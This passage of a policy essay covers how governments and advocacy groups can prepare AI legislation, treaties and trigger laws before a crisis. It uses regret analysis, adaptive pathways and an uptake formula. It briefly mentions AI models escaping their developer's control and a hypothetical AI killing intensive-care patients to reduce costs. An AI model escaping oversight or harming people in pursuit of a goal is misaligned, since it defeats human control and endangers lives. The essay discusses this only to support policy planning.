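The difference between 4 and 5 is small, so the group should check how easily the choice could change. If its lawyers decide that a court would probably block part of the order after a disaster, and cut that score from 6 to 4, the maximum regret for the order and treaty rises to 6. The bill and order then become the better pair, with a maximum regret of 5. The choice changes once the score falls below 5.

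The group might also decide that it was too optimistic about the treaty and cut the treaty's score in a race from 9 to 7. The bill and order then become the better pair again, with a maximum regret of 3 against 4. Their regret has fallen because the best alternative in a race has become worse, even though neither the bill nor the order has improved.

One weakness of regret as a measure is that it can be zero even when every available proposal does badly. If a new law made the order useless in every future, the bill and treaty together would have no regret, because one of them would always be the best available option. But they would still score only 1 out of 10 in a secret leap. The group should therefore look at the scores as well, and treat a future in which every proposal does badly as a reason to write a new one.

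Maximum regret also ignores how likely each future is, so an improbable disaster can decide the result. Lempert and colleagues list this among the problems with Savage's rule, and add that people can manipulate the rule by misreporting how much weight they give to different futures. In the original example, the bill and order together have regret only in a race, while the order and treaty have regret only after a disaster. The bill and order have the lower average regret if a disaster is more than 1.25 times as likely as a race. If the chance of a disaster is 50% and the chance of a race is 30%, their average regret is 1.5, compared with 2 for the order and treaty. People who can't agree on exact probabilities may still agree on whether a disaster is more than 1.25 times as likely as a race.

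Officials may not use the better proposal. In 2008, Henry Paulson had a memo with four options for rescuing the banks and first chose one that he later abandoned. A group can reduce this risk by attaching to each proposal a one-page note that lists the events the proposal suits and those it doesn't.

The next step in robust decision making would be to search for a future in which the winning pair fails. Both measures would fail under a president who opposed any limits on AI, because a president has to sign the order and agree to the treaty. A state law or a company rule would give the group a proposal it could still use in that future, even if it did less good than a federal measure.

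### Planning a sequence of measures

The example treats the choice as a single decision, but a government can start with a modest measure and move to a stronger one. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a way to plan such a sequence, using freshwater management in the Netherlands as their test case.

Haasnoot and colleagues begin by defining success precisely, for example as having a water shortage no more than once in ten years. Each measure has a tipping point, the conditions under which it can no longer meet that standard. The measure's "sell-by date" is when those conditions arrive, which is earlier in some futures than in others. They draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, with each measure as a line and each tipping point as a station where planners have to change lines.

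The IJsselmeer, a large lake, supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing policy would be good enough for about 30 years. Using water more efficiently would be enough until between 2050 and 2070. Raising the lake by 1.1 metres in spring would be enough beyond 2100, but it would be expensive and damage shallow habitats. One sensible sequence therefore starts with efficiency and a rise of ten centimetres, and postpones the choice between a much higher lake and crops that need less fresh water. People who disagree about that later choice can still support the first step. In the meantime, the government has to restrict building near the water, or it may lose the option of raising the lake further.

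The plan also needs signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values that require action. Haasnoot and colleagues want later measures ready before they are needed, in case a window of opportunity opens. For instance, public support for a costly change is likely to be higher after a dry year, and adapting a sluice is cheaper when it is already due for maintenance.

They point out several limits. Most measures take years to carry out, so planners have to act well before the sell-by date. Some signs are hard to read, since a few severe floods may be bad luck rather than climate change. Sell-by dates also depend heavily on the target, which politicians often prefer to keep vague. Newer modelling suggested that the existing policy could last about 50 years if the country would accept a shortage once in ten years. The case study also relied on expert judgement and earlier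 model runs, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test whether the resulting plans work.

For AI, a sequence might start with mandatory incident reports, move to independent testing and end with licensing. The main difficulty is how long each step takes. The share of Anthropic's research that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision had reached 26% by August, after rising by an average of five percentage points a month. At that pace it would pass 50% about five months later. If a government made 50% the trigger for licensing and then needed a year to hire staff and write rules, licensing would start a year after it was needed. To be ready in time, the government would have to begin preparing at a much lower percentage and accept that some of the work might be wasted.

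### Drafting an agreement to keep on the shelf

Chatham House lists three requirements for writing "off-the-shelf" agreements that states could adopt after an AI crisis.

States have to settle the core of the agreement in advance: its scope, main obligations, wording and, in general terms, how to deal with countries that break it. The rest should be modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that suit the sector, institutions and kind of harm involved, and amend them later. The agreement should also be enforceable through existing bodies and procedures, at least at first.

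The core of an agreement between the United States and China on AI accidents could require each country to tell the other within 24 hours if a system escapes control, and to help trace it. Separate modules could cover biological weapons, military systems and financial markets. Enforcement would be the hardest part to write. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, but no existing body could inspect a military AI laboratory.

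Modular drafting also makes it easier for officials to adopt the powers without the protections, as Congress largely did with the surveillance bill of 2000. Drafters should therefore put the limits on a power in the fixed core, preferably in the same clause as the power.

Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Chatham House says that a full US-led draft was ready years before political agreement, and that this sped up the final deal. Informal talks alongside the official negotiations let countries explore ideas without committing themselves.

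The Kigali Amendment supports the three requirements quite well. It added HFCs, a new group of chemicals, to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which already had reporting rules, trade restrictions and a fund to help poorer countries. Negotiators kept the central idea, a phase-down, and gave different groups of countries different timetables. But the amendment is weak evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster preceded the agreement and countries had years to negotiate. They first proposed an amendment in 2009 and were discussing four rival texts by 2015. The companies that made HFCs were also developing substitutes to sell. The draft probably helped, but the existing treaty, which nearly every country had already joined, must have helped at least as much, and there is no comparable treaty for AI.

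Chatham House also proposes that states agree on a draft now and put off the questions of enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they are ready to bring it into force. This would make drafting much easier, but it would leave the most difficult questions for the middle of a crisis, when negotiators have the least time. Drafters could at least write two or three versions of the enforcement section, so that leaders would only have to choose between them instead of starting from nothing.

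### Laws that activate themselves

Legislators can avoid a vote during a crisis by passing a law in advance with a trigger, a condition that puts it into effect. American abortion law is an unusually good test of this approach. By 2022, 13 states had passed bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. The court did so on 24 June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

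The triggers mostly worked as a way to act quickly. NewsNation's *Three more GOP-led states enact abortion ‘trigger laws’* reports that most of the 13 states began enforcing their bans soon after the decision. According to The 19th (2022), the bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota took effect as soon as the court put its opinion online. South Dakota had passed its law 17 years earlier, and no legislator had to act again.

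Elsewhere, one word in the trigger laws delayed abortion bans by weeks. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court judgment triggers abortion bans in states, legislative action in others* (2022) explains that Texas, Tennessee and Idaho had tied their bans to the court's "judgment", a formal document that usually follows the opinion by about a month. The court issued it on 26 July, and the bans began 30 days later. North Dakota's attorney general certified on 28 June, before the court issued its judgment, that the condition had been met, and a judge ruled that he had acted too early. MPR News' *Judge puts hold on North Dakota trigger law banning abortion* (2022) reports that an earlier order from the same judge had given the clinic that sued time to move to Minnesota without interrupting its services.

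Other laws also obstructed the bans. Within two weeks of the decision, judges had temporarily blocked those in Kentucky, Louisiana and Utah. Wyoming's ban never took effect because it was challenged under a 2012 amendment to the state constitution (Washington Examiner, *Wyoming Supreme Court strikes down abortion bans*). Voters had adopted that amendment, on the right to make one's own health care decisions, in reaction to President Obama's health insurance law. The legislature passed two more bans in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court struck them down in January 2026 (Gruver, 2026, *Abortion remains legal in Wyoming as state Supreme Court strikes down ban*).

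Few officials had worked out what to do on the first day. *What Triggers the ‘Trigger Laws’ That Could Ban Abortion?* (Cahn, 2022), an essay published two weeks before the ruling, describes how reporters asked officials in all 13 states for their plans. Only one agency in one state supplied anything in writing. The others gave no clear guidance on questions such as how doctors or police should handle a pregnancy that threatened the patient's life. When the ruling came, clinics had to turn away patients already in the waiting room.

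Passing such laws early also raises a legal objection. Aceves (2022) argues that the bans were void from the start because they contradicted the constitution as the court then interpreted it, and that legislatures would have to pass them again. Most of the bans took effect anyway. An AI law that relied on a power the government didn't yet have could face the same argument, so it's safer to draft one that is valid on the day it passes.

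#### Triggers for AI

A Supreme Court ruling is a very clear trigger because it is public and has a date. An AI trigger would usually be much harder to observe. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its models had escaped in July, and only the companies know how much of their research AI systems are doing. A trigger clause therefore has to state who measures the condition, who certifies it, how quickly they must do so and what happens if they refuse.

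Chatham House recommends emergency powers that activate automatically under predefined conditions, with court review and strict transparency. Automatic activation makes most sense for steps that are easy to reverse. For example, a law could require a company to preserve its records and give investigators access as soon as a serious incident occurred, which would do little harm if the alarm turned out to be false. For a step like shutting down a system that millions of people use, a trigger could instead start a quick examination, like the 72-hour one that Rasser proposes. This would limit delay without letting a faulty measurement shut the system down.

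### Expiry dates and reviews

Numbers are often the first part of a draft to go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. By January 2025, a few months after legislators passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model, and the final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the figure would have required a new bill, while an agency with the power to update the definition could have acted much sooner.

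Winter and Bullock go too far in calling the threshold "more or less obsolete". It would still have covered the largest American developers, and the $6 million excludes the cost of earlier research and failed experiments. But the example shows that a threshold like this one, which the AI Kill Switch Act also uses, can miss a powerful model within months.

Letting an agency update the numbers also has drawbacks. Small companies may want the certainty of a figure in the law, and American courts have recently limited how much Congress can leave to agencies. Being able to change the numbers may also help little if the law's basic concepts are fixed. The EU's AI Act gives regulators wide discretion over which models pose a "systemic risk", but because the act regulates models rather than companies, it is often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has created a new one with its own legal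 duties.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to look at a law again but doesn't guarantee that they will change it. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. By then agencies had organised their work around the powers, and letting them expire looked like the risky choice. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. A sunset clause works better if the law also requires an independent report before the vote, so that legislators have evidence on how officials used the power.

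How long a measure should last depends on the speed of progress. At a tenfold speedup, a six-month emergency order would span five years of progress at the old rate, so a drastic measure would be safer with a thirty-day limit and the option of renewal. A law that sets up a testing office needs to last for years, since few specialists would leave a good job for an office that might close within months.

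An unused draft should also have an expiry date, or a sell-by date in Haasnoot and colleagues' terms. Its first page could give the date of the last review, the facts the draft depends on and the date after which it should be checked before use. Some events should bring that date forward. The July breach was one, because it exposed the gap in the Kill Switch Act's testing exemption.

### "Radical Optionality"

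Winter and Bullock wrote their essay in April, two months before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. They doubt that anyone knows enough to write detailed rules for AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. They recommend that governments avoid strict regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later.

Their case depends on four assumptions. AI of that kind might arrive within ten years. Nobody can say what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Governments will have to oversee it in some way, because it will have military as well as civilian uses. Building institutions that can do this takes years, so governments can't wait until the need is obvious.

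The proposed programme is fairly modest. Companies would report safety information to the government and publish some of it. Employees who warned officials about dangers would have legal protection, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would test models, help companies guard against theft, share information with allies and hire far more technical experts, perhaps including a reserve corps for emergencies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal policy to replace them. Winter and Bullock also favour rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs.

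They support their caution about early rules with cases such as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made largely irrelevant. They also think the American government's light regulation of the early internet looks better in hindsight. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, and a critic could point to technologies that governments regulated too late. The case for capacity is still strong without these examples, because strict rules also need officials who can enforce them.

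The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these measures. They say that even a programme with a 95% chance of being useless would be worthwhile if it had a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history. This is a good argument that current spending is too low. The British AI Security Institute, which they consider the best in the world, has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even that is far too little. But the argument doesn't help governments choose between two such programmes, because it justifies both. Money may also be easier to find than effort or political capital. Congress votes on few AI bills, and a sponsor who uses up goodwill on one has less for the next.

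Both sides can cite the June order. More and better evaluators might have prevented the shutdown by checking Amazon's claim first, but officials who are already hostile to a company can ignore their own experts. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse, and they suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

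#### When capacity is worth more than a text

Capacity is more useful than a detailed plan when officials already have the legal power to act but don't know what is happening or what to do. For example, if one company made a secret leap, a team that had been testing its models for years could recognise the leap, explain it to the president and adapt whatever order was available. Skilled staff can also deal with events that nobody foresaw, whereas a detailed plan may be written for the wrong emergency, as Britain's pandemic strategy was.

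Specific legal text is more useful when the obstacle is a missing legal power. Even an excellent testing office can't license a model if no law allows it to, and if Congress is willing to act for only a few weeks, the clauses need to be ready beforehand. Measures that restrain the government also need specific text. More staff and better information make an agency stronger, but protecting digital minds or stopping a president from using AI against opponents requires limits that are written down and adopted.

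Many of Winter and Bullock's measures also need legislation. They want Congress to pass something like the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act and to make the government's AI testing centre permanent by law. A bill to build capacity is itself a fairly good ready-made proposal, because it would be useful in most futures and would impose little on companies.

Capacity can also make the other proposals better. In the worked example, suppose a strong testing office would raise the order's score after a disaster from 6 to 8, because officials could aim the order at the systems that caused the harm. The maximum regret of the order and treaty would then fall from 4 to 2, a bigger improvement than the group could get by replacing either one with the bill.

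### The cost of upkeep

Winter and Bullock say taxpayers would pay for most of their programme but give no figures for maintaining it. Nobody seems to have published the cost of keeping a set of draft proposals up to date either, so a group has to estimate this itself.

Suppose an organization keeps three proposals ready. Twice a year, a lawyer and a policy researcher both spend a week on each one, checking the law, the technical thresholds and the names of the officials who would use it. That takes 12 person-weeks a year, and a yearly exercise in which officials try to use the drafts might take four more. The total is about a third of one person's working year, or roughly $67,000 if a full-time post costs $200,000. A government team of 40 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $12 million a year, about 180 times as much, though the specialists would also do useful work every day, while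 the drafts would sit unused most of the time.

The three proposals would need different amounts of attention. The bill needs sponsors again in each new Congress. A single court ruling could remove the order's legal basis, and a new president may want a different order. The treaty's wording might stay usable for years, but the people who understand it in Washington and Beijing will change jobs, and replacing those contacts could take longer than revising the text.

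Upkeep is another reason to keep the set small. Preparing all three proposals would reduce the maximum regret in the example from 4 to zero, but only if someone kept all three current. A group with time to maintain only two should give the third to another organisation or withdraw it publicly. Otherwise an official in a hurry may find the old version online and copy a threshold that no longer covers the most dangerous systems.

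## What a proposal prepared now is worth

The cost of keeping a few draft laws up to date is fairly easy to estimate. The benefit is much harder to estimate, because it depends on a crisis that may never come and on officials who may never read the drafts. A group can still make a rough estimate by giving each condition for success a probability, multiplying the probabilities together, and then multiplying the result by how much better the outcome would be than if the group had prepared nothing.

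### The chance of uptake

Expected value = (chance of a window) × (chance that the proposal is relevant and acceptable) × (chance that it reaches the deciders in time) × (chance that they adopt it in usable form) × (improvement) − (cost)

Each chance after the first assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, officials are much more likely to read a proposal on AI accidents the week after an accident than in an ordinary week, so the group should use the higher figure. Adoption in usable form is a separate step because officials may read a draft in time and still prefer another, or adopt the powers it grants without the limits it places on them.

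| Step | Example chance | Evidence that could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| A window opens | 0.5 | Election dates and studies of how often crises lead to new laws |
| The proposal fits the event and is acceptable | 0.4 | Surveys, officials' reactions and tests of the text against past incidents |
| It reaches the deciders in time | 0.3 | Exercises, and whether officials know who would be in charge |
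| They adopt it in usable form | 0.3 | Records of what happened to earlier bills and plans |

With these figures, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, or a little under one in fifty. The figures are illustrative. The best evidence is on adoption, and even that is thin. State legislatures passed about one in six firearm bills, but that rate covers bills at every stage, while the 0.3 applies only to proposals that have already met the other conditions.

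The method can also make success look less likely than it is. Someone who splits the process into ten steps and gives each a 50% chance gets about one in a thousand, usually because they forget how much success at one step helps with the next. The formula also leaves out proposals adopted without a disaster, as California's SB 53 was.

A group with ten such proposals has about a 17% chance that at least one succeeds, if their chances are independent (1 − 0.982¹⁰). If all ten depend on the same window, each has a 3.6% chance if the window opens and none if it stays shut, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15% (0.5 × (1 − 0.964¹⁰)). The two figures are close because each proposal is so unlikely to succeed.

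Relying on one contact lowers the chance of success more. If the same official forwards either all ten proposals or none, the chance of at least one success falls to about 11%, and no number of extra proposals could raise it above 15%. Adding a second, independent contact would raise the chance to about 18%, while an eleventh proposal would barely change it.

Doubling any one of the four chances doubles the result for a single proposal, to 3.6%. An outside group should therefore look for the chance that is easiest to double. It can do very little about the chance of a window, but it might well double the chance that its text arrives in time if it finds a sponsor in the department that would take charge.

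At 1.8%, the improvement has to be worth about 56 times the cost. If writing one proposal and maintaining it for five years costs $150,000, the improvement must be worth at least $8.3 million. That is a small benefit for a national law. The WannaCry attack cost England's health service £92 million, so a rule that prevented a tenth of the damage from one similar attack would be worth more than that.

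### How much difference the proposal makes

The improvement is the hardest term to estimate, and no study gives a figure for it. If there is an 80% chance that another group or the government's own lawyers would have produced an equally good text, only one adoption in five makes a difference, and the bar rises from $8.3 million to about $42 million. This discount probably applies to incident reporting, where several legislatures already have a text to copy, but it applies much less to a right for digital minds to leave their situation.

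AI systems may also do the work later. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that AI strategy researchers should concentrate on decisions people will face before research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. The essay's guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It recommends postponing most work on laws for living alongside superintelligent AI, on dividing up outer space and on the details of AI welfare, on the grounds that far more capable researchers will be able to do it.

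A commenter on the essay agreed with the reasoning but thought it had less effect than it seemed. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, the value of working on it today roughly halves. At 90%, it falls to about a tenth. Halving a project's value often doesn't change its ranking, because some projects are many times more valuable than others. The commenter also doubted that anyone could be 90% sure of such help on many questions. The explosion might happen inside a company that doesn't do this work or share its tools, AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy, or the answer might have to come early so that people have time to get used to it.

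One of the essay's writers replied that 90% confidence is often reasonable, because an intelligence explosion would make many tasks very easy. The writer also suggested that people working on such a question should plan for AI help not arriving. A draft treaty, for example, would need to be usable by diplomats without an AI adviser.

A prepared proposal can also make the outcome worse. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht uses the Maginot Line as an analogy for a bad first response. France built these fortifications against the kind of infantry attack it had faced in the First World War, but in 1940 German motorised forces went round them through the Ardennes. Leicht expects the first big AI shock to have the most political effect, because by the second one politicians will have taken positions and passed laws. A weak proposal that is ready for the first shock could therefore block a better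 one for years.

Suppose four out of five adopted proposals each do 10 units of good, and the fifth does 30 units of harm by displacing a better law. The average benefit is only 2 units, so a group that averaged only the good cases would overestimate the value of its work fivefold. This is a strong reason to have critics attack a draft before a crisis, even if their objections delay the draft.

### What AI drafting would not shorten

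Officials already use AI to draft rules, with mixed results. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and wanted new rules to go from an idea to White House review in 30 days. At a staff demonstration, the system produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one person who attended recalled that it lacked the regulatory text.

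By August, congressional staff were writing bills with Claude and ChatGPT. Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, cites a Politico report that error-filled drafts were overwhelming the lawyers who prepare legislation for the House. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that those lawyers say fixing such a bill takes longer than drafting one. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) similarly finds commercial models still limited at drafting laws, with the best results coming from private legal documents.

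These problems may not last long, since models keep improving and staff will learn to use them better. Unusual proposals could remain difficult for longer than routine ones. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared AI models' reasoning about Romanian Senate bills with the official explanations. The best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning. All the models did adequately on bills that followed a standard template, but they struggled with politically unusual ones and could give plausible but unfounded reasons. The study tested explanations, not legal drafting, but models could have similar trouble with a law on digital minds, which would have few templates to follow.

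Even perfect drafting would save only part of the time needed to put a policy in place. An AI system could write an incident-reporting bill in minutes, check it against existing law and adapt it for fifty states. It could not make a committee chair willing to sponsor the bill, get two departments to agree on which of them should run the scheme, or give a foreign government a reason to trust a promise. Officials also need time to hear companies' objections and to test in an exercise whether their staff can follow the rules.

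AI might also shorten the slow work of getting politicians used to an idea. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests AI tutors that keep them informed. But it also notes that officials choose their advisers largely by personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideology, even though impartial experts are already available. A politician who ignores good human advice for those reasons may well ignore good AI advice too.

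A group that expects AI to do the drafting can still prepare now. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend gathering data and writing well-defined questions now, so that AI systems become useful sooner. For a reporting law, the group could collect the facts of past incidents and state which ones the law should cover. An AI system could then test any new draft against those incidents in the first hour of a crisis. This work would also help if the lawyers had to draft without AI.

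### Research, advocacy or waiting for a crisis

People who worry about AI risk disagree about which part of the chain most needs money.

Some of those who lobby governments think the current bottleneck is a lack of political will. In their view, companies and governments already have a long list of cheap safety measures they haven't adopted, so another research paper adds little. By their count, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. They also estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer at least as many advocates as researchers. They want several groups to make the same case repeatedly, because one meeting with a minister's staff changes very little. They would still fund research on open questions, such as whether AI systems can be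 sentient.

The main difficulty for this view is that officials who agree with a proposal often do nothing until a crisis comes. But a commenter on *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* points out that officials usually cooperate with people who openly say they are trying to make an idea acceptable over time, and get annoyed only with advocates who don't realise how radical their request is. Repeated meetings may therefore be useful even when no official can act yet.

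Leicht doubts that a helpful crisis will come. Good safeguards may prevent small disasters without ruling out a very large one, and job losses may build up too gradually to cause a single shock. Politicians may respond to a cyberattack with ordinary security rules before investigators discover that AI was involved. Or the shock may concern a different issue, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic, and bring people who distrust today's AI policy experts into the debate. Leicht would fund ways to trace harm to AI quickly, and alliances with groups such as unions that would have influence after a different kind of shock.

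The July breach supports part of this argument, since the public learned whose AI was responsible only when OpenAI announced it. Leicht also expected near misses to get little public attention, but this one made national news and helped promote several bills despite doing modest damage. Congress had passed none of them by December, which fits Leicht's broader warning against relying on shocks.

In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to the hope that a smaller disaster will win the argument for people who have been warning about AI. Elmore thinks such an event changes minds only if people already know that this kind of event would confirm the danger, they recognise it quickly, and it points to an obvious next step. Elmore imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering.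 Hospitals first blame power cuts and faulty software, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. Elmore would therefore put the effort into public education and organising now.

A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* accepted most of this but argued that people who expect sudden opportunities should keep finished proposals in reserve, protect their credibility by saving some arguments for the right moment, and build relationships before they need them. Elmore agreed with these suggestions and saw no conflict with the essay, as long as enough people also do the slow work of persuasion. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how bluntly to talk before a crisis. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that ambiguous events in particular are worth preparing for, because governments could respond to one either well or badly and a little preparation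 might decide which.

Other advocates complain that good ideas go years without being turned into legal text. They want researchers to write the actual bill, waiver or company charter. Drafting forces researchers to make choices that they can avoid in a general paper, such as which department should run a new office. One group learned while drafting that the federal standards agency had no interest in enforcing AI rules, which it probably wouldn't have learned from published papers. Critics reply that some ideas should be dropped before drafting, because closer study may show them to be useless or harmful. Advocates of drafting used to assume that congressional lawyers would tidy up a rough text. Those lawyers now have more AI-written bills than they can handle, so an outside group needs to do more of that work itself.

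| View | What to fund next | Chance it would mainly raise |
|---|---|---|
| Political will is the bottleneck | Advocates who meet officials repeatedly | The proposal is acceptable and reaches the deciders |
| Leicht | Faster tracing of harm to AI, and broader alliances | People recognise the event as an AI problem in time |
| Elmore | Public education and organising | The public and officials accept the proposal |
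| Keep proposals in reserve | Finished texts and relationships with officials | The proposal arrives in time |
| Ideas need legal text | Drafters, then people to promote the drafts | Officials adopt the proposal in usable form |

The formula can help a group choose between these for a particular proposal. Suppose $200,000 would pay for either an advocate, who raises the chance of reaching the deciders from 0.3 to 0.45, or a better draft, which raises the chance of usable adoption from 0.3 to 0.36. The advocate would bring the overall chance to 2.7%, and the better draft would bring it to about 2.2%. The advocate could also promote the group's other proposals, while the extra drafting would help only this one.

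If no legal text exists, drafting looks much more worthwhile. The chance of usable adoption might then be only 0.05, and raising it to 0.3 would increase the overall chance sixfold. The proposed power-sharing deal between the United States and China is in roughly this position. Incident reporting already has plenty of text, so its supporters probably need sponsors more than another draft. For digital minds, nobody yet knows which legal rights would be desirable, so a skilled advocate might only make a legislature more likely to pass the wrong ones.
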